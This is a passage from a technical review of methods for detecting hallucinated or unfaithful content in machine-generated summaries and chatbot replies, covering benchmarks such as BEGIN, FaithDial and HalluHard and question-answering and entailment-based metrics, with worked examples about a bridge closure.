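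They also swapped the two formulas, using engagingness to predict "uses knowledge" and groundedness to predict "interesting". The regressor's correlation with "uses knowledge" fell from 0.66 to 0.48 on PersonaChat and from 0.52 to 0.32 on TopicalChat, so it matters that groundedness ignores the conversation history. The case for a separate engagingness formula is weaker, because four of the twelve swaps raised the correlation, and three of those were for "interesting".

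None of these tests measures faithfulness. A reply can use the knowledge text and invent things as well. Compare two possible replies about the bridge:

- Buses will replace the trains while engineers inspect the steelwork.
- Buses will replace the trains on Sunday while engineers inspect the steelwork of the closed Forth Bridge. Ministers ordered it after frightened passengers reported loose bolts near Dalmeny station.

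Without function words, the short reply has six words, all supported. The long one has ten supported words and ten invented ones. Suppose an accurate estimator gives each supported word 0.95 and each invented word 0.2:

$$6 \times 0.95 = 5.7 \qquad\qquad 10 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.2 = 11.5$$

The long reply scores twice as high as the short one even though half of it is made up. The story about the loose bolts adds 2 points to the total. No alignment score is negative, so an extra word can lower the total only by lowering the scores of the words around it. A reply of 29 invented words would total 5.8, which is also higher than the score of the short, faithful reply.

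Averaging would rank the two replies correctly, at 0.95 and 0.58, but it would again penalise sympathy and questions. Neither way of combining the scores can distinguish a false claim from a remark that makes no claim, because the alignment scores don't contain that information.

Groundedness is still useful for checking whether a chatbot uses its knowledge text at all. A system that answers everything with "I'm not sure about that" gets a low total. A developer could use groundedness to compare two versions of a chatbot if their replies are about equally long, but would need a separate check for invented content.

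### Labelling replies as faithful, unfaithful or generic

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, had people judge faithfulness directly. Their benchmark, BEGIN, contains 12,288 replies from four dialogue systems. The researchers trained each system separately on three collections of human conversations: TopicalChat, CMU-DoG, which is about films, and Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker tells another about a topic using sentences from Wikipedia. Three annotators saw each reply with its knowledge text and the previous turn, and chose one of three labels:

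- **Fully attributable:** the knowledge text supports all the information in the reply. This is what faithful means here.
- **Not attributable:** the knowledge text fails to support at least some of the information, whether or not it is true.
- **Generic:** the reply is too vague to convey any information, as in "I don't know about that".

The "generic" label exists because admitting ignorance is better than making something up, and with only two labels a chatbot's admission would have to count as either faithful or hallucinated. The labels have no separate category for personal stories and opinions, though. Under the instructions, these count as unsupported information, whereas *TRUE* exempts opinions. In a pilot, the researchers also tried to separate contradictions from unsupported additions and off-topic remarks, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define.

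The annotators found 70% of the replies unfaithful, 24% faithful and 6% generic. In one case, the knowledge text mentions that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*, and separately that *Pokémon* has more than 750 episodes. The system replied that Ringo Starr created *Pokémon* in 1952 and George Carlin directed it. Most of the names in that reply appear in the knowledge text, so a metric that counts matching words would find many matches.

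BEGIN's main finding is that existing metrics make this mistake. Dziri and colleagues tested eight of them, comparing each reply with its knowledge text. They did not test CTC, but they did test BERTScore, which works much like CTC's embedding matching. Faithful replies had higher median scores than unfaithful ones, but unfaithful replies that reused long phrases from the knowledge text scored higher on average than faithful replies that paraphrased it. This was true even of Q², a metric based on asking questions, although only Q² clearly separated faithful from unfaithful replies among the paraphrases.

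Word-overlap and similarity metrics also gave generic replies lower median scores than unfaithful ones, so tuning a chatbot to raise such a score could teach it to invent facts instead of admitting ignorance.

Results were worse on collections with longer knowledge texts. The average text has 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the similarity metrics and Q² gave faithful and unfaithful replies nearly identical scores. The three collections also differ in subject and style, so length may not be the cause, but the result is worrying for systems that work from whole documents.

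Trained classifiers did no better. The best one averaged an F1 of 0.46 over the three labels, while individual annotators' labels had a precision above 95% against the majority label.

### Removing unsupported content from human conversations

Chatbots trained on these conversations invented so much partly because the people in them did too. In *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) had workers check the knowledgeable speaker's replies in 5,649 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. The workers judged 71.4% of the replies hallucinated and 20.9% faithful.

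The workers then edited the conversations to make a faithful version. The person asking questions could still say anything, but the knowledgeable speaker became a bot that could give only information from the knowledge text. The bot had to reply conversationally and say so when the text didn't contain the answer. The workers could not copy phrases from the text, so that faithful replies would not simply be quotations. They rewrote 21,447 replies, about 85% of the total.

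In one conversation, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The knowledge text is an encyclopedia sentence defining surfing. The original reply begins "I absolutely love to surf". In the edited reply, the speaker says that surfing is impossible for a virtual bot, sympathises about the sharks and explains what a surfer does. The original reply may well have been true of the person who typed it, but a chatbot trained on it would learn to claim hobbies it doesn't have.

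The edited reply also shows that faithfulness is hard to define for dialogue. Under Dziri and colleagues' formal definition, a reply is faithful only if some part of the knowledge text entails it, meaning that the reply cannot be false if that part is true. Taken literally, this definition excludes even the edited reply, because a definition of surfing doesn't entail that the speaker is a bot or feels sorry for anyone. In practice, the annotators accepted such remarks and applied the definition to claims about the topic. On that reading, three new workers judged 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful.

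The before-and-after pairs were also used to train a detector, which the paper calls a critic, to label replies as faithful or hallucinated. It reached 86.5% accuracy on the paper's own test set, but its results on new chatbots are much less convincing. Dziri and colleagues trained the language model T5 on either the original or the edited conversations, then had both the critic and people classify its replies. The table shows the share of replies that each classified as hallucinated. The contrastive version of T5 had extra training to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones.

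| Chatbot | Critic | People |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| T5 trained on FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| T5 trained on FaithDial, contrastive | 1.4% | 19.9% |

Human judgements and the critic's scores both indicate that the edited data helped a great deal, but people found five times as many hallucinations in the plain FaithDial model's replies as the critic flagged. The gap probably comes from the critic's training data. All 14,000 of its hallucinated examples were original replies, while most of its 20,000 faithful examples were edited. The critic could therefore learn to recognise the editors' style, and a chatbot trained on the same edited replies would pick up that style even when it invents something.

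The critic's score on BEGIN is inconclusive. The paper reports 71.6, compared with 61.1 for the same model trained on general entailment data, but describes such scores as accuracy in one place and F1 in another. If they are accuracies, 71.6% is close to what a model would get by labeling every reply unfaithful, since about 70% of the benchmark's replies are.

The chatbot did not become less engaging when it stopped inventing details such as hobbies. Human raters scored each faithful reply from 1 to 4 for how well it drew the other person into conversation. The average score rose from 1.72 for T5 trained on the original data to 2.33 for T5 trained on the edited data.

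### Checking replies against the sources they cite

BEGIN and FaithDial give the system a short knowledge text. Current assistants often choose and cite their own sources, so a detector must check both whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) test this setting in *HalluHard*. They argue that whether a model stays within a supplied text depends partly on how well it follows instructions, which makes this a poor measure of its tendency to hallucinate.

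HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, giving three replies per conversation. Every question tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims. For the first three subjects, the checking works as follows:

1. A language model extracts factual claims from the reply, each with its citation. The evaluation samples five claims per reply.
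2. Another model searches the web in up to five rounds, stopping when it has enough evidence.
3. The program downloads the pages or PDF files and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge model decides whether the reference is right and whether its content supports the claim. Failing either test makes the claim a hallucination.

This handles small talk well, because a greeting or a question contains no cited claim to extract. But it also leaves uncited facts unchecked.

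The second test catches errors that a checker would miss if it only confirmed that the cited paper exists. One model's output correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but wrongly described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that do not change over time.

The table shows hallucination rates in percent for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. For programming, the rate is the share of whole replies that contain an invented package, import or function call.

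| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

The averages combine hallucination rates measured per claim with rates measured per reply. Over the three subjects scored by claim, the rates with web search are 46% for GPT-5.2 and 31% for Opus 4.5, a wider gap than in the averages. Both models now have successors, which may well do better, since the more capable versions within each model family tested generally hallucinated less.

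Web search prevented most invented references. On research questions, it cut wrong references from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. But the cited source still didn't support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. The models' choice of sources may explain part of this difference. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read and summarise correctly.

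The judge is itself a detector and makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten research replies. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of content decisions. Because the judge disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of content decisions, a measured hallucination rate of 30% is a rough estimate. Nobody checked the judge against people in this way on legal or medical claims.

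In a conversation, unlike a single summary, errors can also carry over from one reply to the next. Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose in later turns in the subjects that require citations, and they suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply came back later. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

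## Checking a summary by asking questions

HalluHard avoids penalising small talk by checking one claim at a time. Question-answering metrics also check an output piece by piece, but they turn each piece into a question and answer it from the source. The output's score falls if this answer differs from the one in the output, or if the source contains no answer.

### From a phrase to a score

Most versions of the method follow the same steps:

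1. A parser picks out phrases in the output to serve as answers, usually names and other noun phrases.
2. A question-generation model writes a question for each phrase, with the output as context.
3. A question-answering model answers each question from the output. If it doesn't recover the original phrase, the program discards the question as faulty.
4. The question-answering model answers the remaining questions from the source. It can also reply that the source contains no answer.
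5. The program scores how similar each answer is to the original phrase, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.

For $K$ phrases $a_1$ to $a_K$ with questions $q_1$ to $q_K$, the result is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\operatorname{sim}\big(a_k,\ \text{answer}(q_k, \text{source})\big)$$

Suppose a summary of the bridge article contains the sentence "The Tay Bridge will close to trains on Sunday", which names the wrong Scottish bridge. The steps might produce this:

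| Phrase in the summary | Question | Answer from the article | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Tay Bridge | What will close to trains on Sunday? | the Forth Bridge | 0.5 |
| trains | What will the bridge close to on Sunday? | trains | 1 |
| Sunday | When will the bridge close to trains? | Sunday | 1 |

The similarity here is word F1, the usual choice in early versions. Ignoring "the", each bridge's name has two words and they share only "Bridge", so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The first question finds the error, but the wrong name still gets half marks. The two correct phrases then raise the sentence's average to 0.83, as they would also raise CTC's average.

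### The first versions and the case for them

Two groups published metrics of this kind in spring 2020. QAGS, by Wang and colleagues, takes ten phrases from the summary and writes ten questions for each. It discards duplicates, very short questions and any that the summary doesn't answer, then keeps the 20 most probable. A BERT model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary, and QAGS compares the two answers. On CNN/DailyMail summaries, the correlation with human ratings rose with the number of questions, from 0.42 with five to 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50.

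In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) compared the answer from the article directly with the phrase in the summary. They tested the metric only on sentences that the summariser had not copied from the article, which are harder to check. Its correlation with human judgements was low, at 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum, but none of the other metrics they tried had a significant correlation on XSum.

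The main argument for QAGS is that it concentrates on facts, while ROUGE counts every word equally. Wang and colleagues give the example of adding "not" to a sentence. This example suits QAGS slightly awkwardly, because "not" isn't a noun phrase and QAGS will never generate a question to which it is the answer.

They also argue that the questions help explain the score. In one of their examples, an article reports a knife attack by Usman Khan at Fishmongers' Hall in London, but the summary names the attacker as Faisal Khan and places the attack in a Cambridge University building. QAGS produces the questions "What is the attacker's name?" and "Where did the attack take place?", and the article and summary give different answers to each. An editor can act on these mismatched answers much more easily than on a score of 0.4.

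Deng and colleagues objected that averaging word scores is simpler than running a question writer and a question answerer. Averaging was also more accurate in 2021. The better CTC classifier had correlations of 0.62 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.32 for XSum, compared with 0.55 and 0.17 for QAGS.

### Where the steps fail

The program selects only noun phrases as answers, so it never asks a question whose answer is a wrong verb. For example, a summary might say the bridge will open to trains on Sunday when the article says it will close. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that about 26% of the unsupported tokens in their test summaries lay outside names and noun phrases. The method can still catch such an error indirectly. The question "What will open to trains on Sunday?" contains the wrong verb, and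 an accurate answering model will reply that the article doesn't mention anything opening.

Early answering models made many mistakes. When Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions about XSum summaries by hand, they found that the model answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article, but only 1.75% wrongly from the summary. The articles are much longer than the summaries and use different wording. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions and judged that the answering model responded correctly to 78%. Many of its mistakes were about whether the article contained an answer.

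The questions were usually sound. Durmus and colleagues found that about 94% of their questions were mostly grammatical and correct. In QAGS, 8.75% of the questions were nonsense and another 3% had no answer even in the summary.

Comparing answers by their words causes further errors. In one QAGS example, the question is where archaeologists found some mummified birds. The answer from the article is "six separate catacombs", and the answer from the summary is "ancient Egypt". Both are right, but they score 0 because they share no words. Differences in wording affected 8% of QAGS questions and about 16% of FEQA questions.

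Checking a summary with questions also takes more computation. For one summary, QAGS may run its answering model on up to 100 candidate questions to filter them, then on another 20 to answer them from the article, while CTC's classifier needs one pass. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) left out question-answering metrics because of the computation required and because they considered it necessary to train the question writer on the same dataset. The second reason seems too strong. When Wang and colleagues switched to a question writer trained on Wikipedia instead of CNN articles, the CNN/DailyMail correlation fell only from 0.55 to 0.52.

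### Testing each component separately

In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for the best version of each component. They started from their best combination, replaced one component at a time and measured balanced accuracy on SummaC, a benchmark of six human-labelled sets of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a metric passes and the share of unfaithful ones that it flags, so guessing gives 50%. The best combination scored 77.5% on the validation data. The table shows the replacement that lowered the score most for each component.

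| Component | Choice in QAFactEval | Worst replacement | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer phrases | Noun phrases | Named entities only | 66.4% | 11.1 |
| Question writer | BART, trained to turn statements into questions | Smaller T5, trained on Wikipedia questions | 67.0% | 10.5 |
| Unanswerable questions | Filter and penalty | Neither | 67.4% | 10.1 |
| Answer comparison | Model trained on human judgements | Exact match | 68.4% | 9.1 |
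| Answering model | Large Electra | UnifiedQA | 75.7% | 1.8 |

The choice of phrases mattered most, by a narrow margin, because using only named entities gave too few phrases to cover a summary's content. The summaries had three named entities each on average, while the other selection methods found more than ten phrases. Those other methods differed from each other by at most 1.8 points. The question writer is harder to get right, since every alternative was at least 2.4 points worse.

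The best question-writing model also wrote the clumsiest questions. It copied most of its words from the summary, and its questions were about 17 tokens long, compared with about 10 for the other models. For example, one summary correctly reports that Paul Merson, a football pundit, was unhappy about Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A more fluent model wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answer from the article was that Townsend shouldn't have been in the squad. This scored 0.30 against the expected phrase, "Townsend's call-up". The best model wrote "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" This is ungrammatical, but the extra words led the answering model to the expected phrase, which scored 1.

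QAFactEval drops a question if the summary doesn't answer it, and scores it 0 if the source doesn't. Without this penalty, the answering model would have to give its best guess. For "What will open to trains on Sunday?" that guess would probably be the Forth Bridge, which matches the summary, so the wrong verb would go undetected. But the penalty can also lower a faithful summary's score. For an article on the band Twisted Sister, the model wrongly found no answer to "Who will perform two shows?", so a correct phrase scored 0.

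The small effect of the answering model is surprising, given how many wrong answers people found in QAGS. Wang and colleagues also found that a BERT model that did much better on a standard question-answering test gave no better correlations. But Fabbri and colleagues varied only the model that supplied the answers, and kept the same model for deciding whether a question had an answer. Their result therefore shows only that the wording of the answers matters little. The drop of 10.1 points indicates that the decision about answerability matters a good deal.

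On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8%. The best earlier question-based metric, *QuestEval* (2021), scored 68.2%, and the best entailment metric scored 75.7%. Combining QAFactEval with entailment scores and tuning the combination on labelled data raised the score to 79.5%, so the two kinds of metric detect partly different errors.

QAFactEval also weakened the CTC objection. On the ratings collected for QAGS, it reached correlations of 0.68 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.44 for XSum, compared with CTC's best of 0.66 and 0.32. The gain on XSum is large enough to take seriously, even though the numbers come from different papers. But the complaint about complexity still applies, because QAFactEval's three main models have about 1.1 billion parameters in total, roughly three times as many as CTC's classifier, and they run on every phrase.

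### Errors that spread through the questions

The questions in the Tay Bridge table were convenient because only the first concerned the wrong name and the other two referred to "the bridge". A question writer that copies from the summary is more likely to produce "When will the Tay Bridge close to trains?" and "What will the Tay Bridge close to on Sunday?" The article doesn't contain an answer to either, so both get 0.

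The sentence's score then falls from 0.83 to 0.17, which is more appropriate for a false sentence. But the scores for its parts now give a backwards explanation of the error, because "Sunday" and "trains" are right and score 0, while "the Tay Bridge" is wrong and scores 0.5.

Kamoi and colleagues found that the questions often repeat invented details from the summary. They tested QuestEval and QAFactEval on three sets of summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. On one set of unfaithful XSum summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained invented material copied from the summary. On CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval correctly recognized 93% of supported phrases as supported when the question was free of such errors, but only 65% when it contained an invented detail. On all three sets, a simple rule that flags any noun, number, adjective or pronoun missing from the article located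 the errors better than either metric.

Shorter questions copy fewer errors from the summary, but they can be too vague. For example, one summary correctly mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire. The question "Where was there heavy rain?" could equally be answered with Norfolk and Lincolnshire, which the article also mentions, and the metric would then mark Cambridgeshire as wrong.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether better-written questions would help by having people write 2,186 short, medium and long questions for 150 summaries. Questions of each length located errors no better than QAFactEval's automatically generated ones. Choosing the best question for each phrase afterwards did help, but that requires knowing where the errors are. They recommend entailment metrics instead, because asking a question that repeats nearly the whole summary sentence amounts to testing whether the source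 entails that sentence.

These results weaken the claim that a failed question explains the verdict, but they cast much less doubt on the verdict itself. An unfaithful summary deserves a low score no matter which phrase loses marks. A person who sees "When will the Tay Bridge close to trains?" next to "no answer" may notice that the bridge is wrong, whereas a program that automatically corrects the lowest-scoring phrase would change the day instead.

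### Questions about dialogue replies

*Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapts the method to chatbots that work from a knowledge text. It mainly changes how the answers are compared. If two answers differ in wording, Q² adds the question before each one and compares them with an entailment model. For example, it tests whether "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" entails the same question followed by "LA". Entailment scores 1, and a contradiction or a missing answer scores 0. If the model finds neither entailment nor contradiction, Q² uses word F1.

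One chatbot had a text describing the giant panda as a "conservation reliant vulnerable species" and replied that pandas are reliant on vulnerable species. Word matching would probably miss that error. Q² generated the question "What are they reliant on?", found the answer "conservation" in the text, and gave the chatbot's answer, "vulnerable species", a score of 0.

Honovich and colleagues tested Q² on 300 faithful and 300 unfaithful replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. It classified 77.3% correctly, versus 73.1% when it compared answers by word F1 alone and 65.3% for the entailment model applied directly to the whole reply. It caught 87% of the unfaithful replies but also flagged 32% of the faithful ones. On TopicalChat, its correlation with the "uses knowledge" ratings was 0.47, close to the 0.52 of CTC's best regressor, although Honovich and colleagues left out conversations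 that had no knowledge text.

Q² can still mark a reply down for including small talk. To avoid checking opinions against an encyclopedia, it discards questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your". But one chatbot correctly replied that purple is between red and blue, and added that purple was its favourite colour. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", with "my favorite color" as the expected answer, and marked the reply down.

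The 600 test replies contained little pure chit-chat, because the annotators had skipped faithful replies of that kind. Q² found no valid question for 6–8% of the test replies, compared with about 20% of randomly chosen ones. When it finds no valid question, it applies the entailment model to the whole reply, an approach that was the weakest of the three options in the test.

### Large language models as question writers and answerers

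A large language model can now do every step without special training. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) notes that this makes the method much easier to build, but that the model may hallucinate while writing or answering the questions. It therefore adds a check in which the model writes an expected answer along with each question, then answers the question from the summary. The share of answers that match shows how reliable the process is. This check is sensible, but it only tests answering from the summary, which is easier than answering from the article. In QAGS, nearly all the wrong answers came from the article.

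*LongSumEval* (2026) applies the method to summaries of long documents. A language model writes question–answer pairs from the summary, and the metric compares each answer with the one from the source. Similarities below a threshold count as 0, so with a threshold of 0.6, "the Tay Bridge" would score 0 instead of 0.5. The metric still relies on older similarity measures, such as shared words or the cosine between vectors, and has the same weaknesses as they do.

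Plain-language medical summaries often add explanations that are absent from the original paper. *PlainQAFact* (2025) classifies each sentence as a simplification or an added explanation. It checks the added explanations against retrieved outside knowledge, so for those sentences it measures factuality rather than faithfulness to the original paper.

The most promising change is to the questions. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) breaks a text into question–answer pairs that each express a single relation, such as who died, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing some of the pairs. It then tests whether the source entails each pair. The score is the share of supported pairs, which is 7 out of 12 in the paper's example. In the bridge sentence, one pair could cover what will close and another when it will close, so the wrong name need not affect the question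 about Sunday. Verbs are also easier to cover, because each pair describes a relation rather than just a noun phrase. However, the result now depends on the entailment judgement, much as Kamoi and colleagues recommended.

The clearest test of whether language models fix the weak steps would be to repeat the QAFactEval experiment with a current model in each role. Without that experiment, the evidence is indirect, and on answerability it is mixed. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.88 for three open models at recognising when a text doesn't answer a question. But one of those results combines an F1 of 0.90 with an accuracy of 83%, which is possible only if at least 72% of the questions belong to the class being scored. Assigning every question to that class would give an F1 of 0.84 or more. *Load-Bearing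 Context* (2026) cites several studies, some of them old, in which language models often answered confidently without enough evidence.

Better models should help most with paraphrases, since a language model can recognise that "LA" and "Los Angeles" are the same place. They should improve the fluency of the questions less, because it was already good in 2020. They may not prevent copied errors, which even people writing the questions couldn't avoid. A model that can reliably tell when the article has no answer could probably also judge the original sentence directly, in one call instead of a dozen.

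## Checking whether the source entails each sentence or claim

Natural language inference (NLI) is the long-standing task of judging a sentence directly against a text. A model reads a premise and a hypothesis and puts the pair into one of three classes. If the premise is "Buses will replace the trains", the hypothesis "The trains will not run" is an entailment, "The trains will run as normal" is a contradiction, and "The buses will be free" is neutral, because it could be true or false given the premise.

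To test faithfulness, a detector treats the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. It should then label intrinsic errors as contradictions and extrinsic errors as neutral. Most detectors merge these two classes into "unsupported".

NLI models were already close to human accuracy on sentence pairs when researchers tried them on summaries, but there they did little better than guessing. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports that a BERT model trained on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, had a balanced accuracy of 51.5% on sentences from news summaries.

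Length seems to be a large part of the problem. NLI premises are mostly single sentences, while the articles in this test averaged 33 sentences. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-sentence article and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Given both full texts, an NLI model gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entails the summary. When the model compared the last summary sentence with each article sentence separately, no pair scored above 0.04.

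The test was also a somewhat unfair measure of NLI. Kryściński and colleagues removed all the neutral pairs from MNLI before training, so their model was never trained on hypotheses that were unsupported but not contradicted.

### Training on altered news sentences

Kryściński and colleagues generated training data for a classifier called FactCC. A program picks a random sentence from a news article and labels it as supported, because it comes from the article. Machine-translating it into another language and back produces a paraphrase, also labelled as supported. Simple rules then make unsupported versions by swapping a name, a number or a pronoun, or by adding or removing "not". One swap turned "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The resulting dataset has about a million examples, half of them unsupported, and was used to train BERT to judge a single sentence against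 a whole article.

FactCC's balanced accuracy was 74.2% on 503 summary sentences that its developers had labelled, but it did much worse on other people's data. Laban and colleagues measured an average of 62.8% over six datasets, and 57.6% on the XSum summaries from Maynez and colleagues. One reason may be that the rules used to create FactCC's training data take every replacement name and number from the same article, so the data contain no invented details, which are common in XSum summaries. CTC's training data, by contrast, contain many invented details but few mix-ups. Kryściński and colleagues found that most of FactCC's mistakes involved violations of common sense, which people spot easily but which are hard to produce by rule.

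A variant of FactCC also highlights the suspicious words and the relevant passage of the article. With these highlights, people checking summaries took 178 seconds on average instead of 225, and their agreement rose from 0.16 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the extra agreement may be because everyone saw the same highlights.

### Comparing every pair of sentences

Laban and colleagues went back to ordinary NLI models but changed what the models read. SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the model on every pair. For a source with $M$ sentences and a summary with $N$, this fills a matrix in which $E_{ij}$ is the probability that source sentence $i$ entails summary sentence $j$. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them:

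$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{1 \le i \le M} E_{ij}$$

The bridge article has two sentences. Suppose a summary has three, and an NLI model gives these scores:

| Source sentence | "Buses will replace the trains." | "Engineers will inspect the steelwork." | "The bridge will close on Saturday." |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge will close to trains on Sunday while engineers inspect its steelwork. | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
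| Buses will replace the trains, and normal service will resume on Monday morning. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The summary's score is the mean of the bottom row, 0.66. The matrix also shows which summary sentence is unsupported and where the article supports the other two.

"The Forth Bridge will reopen to trains on Monday morning" would be a faithful replacement for the Saturday sentence, but confirming this takes both source sentences, because one names the bridge and the other gives the time service resumes. A model that checks it against one source sentence at a time might give scores of 0.10 and 0.25. The summary's score would then be 0.73, barely higher than that of the summary with the wrong day.

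Kryściński and colleagues had already argued against checking sentence by sentence, because a summary sentence may combine several parts of the article and pronouns tie the article's sentences together. SummaC-ZS, which does check sentence by sentence, still averaged 72.1% over the six datasets, compared with 62.8% for FactCC and 69.4% for QuestEval, the best question-answering metric in the comparison. Summarisers trained on CNN/DailyMail mostly reworded single sentences, so one source sentence was usually enough to check each summary sentence. SummaC-ZS scored only 58.4% on the XSum summaries, each of which condenses an article into one sentence.

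A trained version, SummaC-Conv, uses all the scores in a column instead of just the highest, because the highest score may be a fluke. It counts how many scores fall into each of 50 ranges, then uses learned weights to turn the counts into one score for the summary sentence. This raised the average to 74.4%.

Laban and colleagues attribute these results to using sentence pairs, but their comparison of input sizes supports this less clearly. The table shows the balanced accuracy of SummaC-ZS with two underlying NLI models, one trained only on MNLI and the other on both MNLI and VitaminC, a dataset based on Wikipedia edits in which a small factual change often reverses the correct label.

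| Source split into | Summary split into | MNLI | MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not split | Not split | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Not split | Sentences | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraphs | Sentences | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Sentences | Sentences | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both the source and the summary adds 14 points when the model is trained on MNLI alone. It adds nothing with VitaminC, apparently because the better training data already solves much of the same problem, and the best result then comes from checking each summary sentence against the whole article. SummaC-Conv, which requires a split source, benefits from small units, but it does slightly better with blocks of two source sentences (74.7%) than with single sentences.

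AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, uses larger blocks of source text. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how the metric splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the output into sentences. A RoBERTa model scores every sentence against every chunk, and the metric averages each sentence's highest score, as SummaC-ZS does. These scores apply to sentences, unlike CTC's alignment scores, which apply to tokens. The whole bridge article fits into one chunk, so AlignScore could handle the sentence about Monday, but it still can't combine evidence from two chunks. The model's training data are also broader than SummaC's, drawn from seven tasks that include question answering and paraphrase detection as well as NLI.

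### Entailment and question answering on the same data

*TRUE* compared 12 metrics on its 11 datasets, and three clearly outperformed the rest. One was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters that read the whole source at once. It was fine-tuned on ANLI, a set of NLI pairs that people wrote to fool existing models. The others were SummaC-ZS and a version of Q², the question-answering metric for dialogue, rebuilt on the same T5. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100. The average excludes two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data.

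| Data | T5 trained on ANLI | SummaC-ZS | Q² | Mean of all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail summaries from QAGS | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 87.7 |
| XSum summaries from QAGS | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Dialogue replies from the Q² paper | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 82.8 |
| DialFact, claims made in conversation | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 90.4 |
| Average of nine datasets | 81.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 86.0 |

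The next best metric, BARTScore, averaged 72.2. Entailment was far ahead on XSum, while Q² did best on two of the three dialogue datasets. The average of the three scores beat each individual score by at least 4.5 points. It works mostly as a majority vote, since in 85% of the cases where it was right and at least one of the three metrics was wrong, only one was wrong. Entailment and Q² overlap, though, because Q² uses an NLI model to compare answers.

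Ye and colleagues also rely on agreement between metrics. They train summarisers on pairs of summaries, and keep a pair only if SummaC-Conv and a similarity metric both score the same summary higher.

A size comparison in *TRUE* again suggests that a better model can replace splitting the text. The 11-billion-parameter model matched SummaC without splitting anything, while a smaller T5 with the same training averaged 76.8. All three leading metrics, including SummaC, performed worse on sources of more than 200 tokens.

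*TRUE* also examined 80 examples that all three metrics had misclassified. The human label seemed to be wrong in 35 of them, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100, so some of the apparent failures were correct verdicts. Many of the real failures involved a small error in a mostly correct text. For example, all three metrics missed the error when a source explained that "philately" is the English version of a French word and the reply called "philately" itself French. Metrics also wrongly penalized small talk, such as "I've never heard of stamps".

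### Training a small model to combine facts

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, set out to train a small model that could connect evidence from different sentences. In their example, a summary reports that experts dispute the airlines' claim that weather and labour problems are beyond their control. In the source interview, one speaker mentions both problems, and another accepts the point about weather but rejects the one about labour. The summary is wrong about the weather, but a checker can detect this error only by checking each part of the sentence and combining the two speakers' remarks.

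Existing NLI data contain few cases like this, so Tang and colleagues had language models write them. The main recipe runs as follows, again with invented sentences about the bridge:

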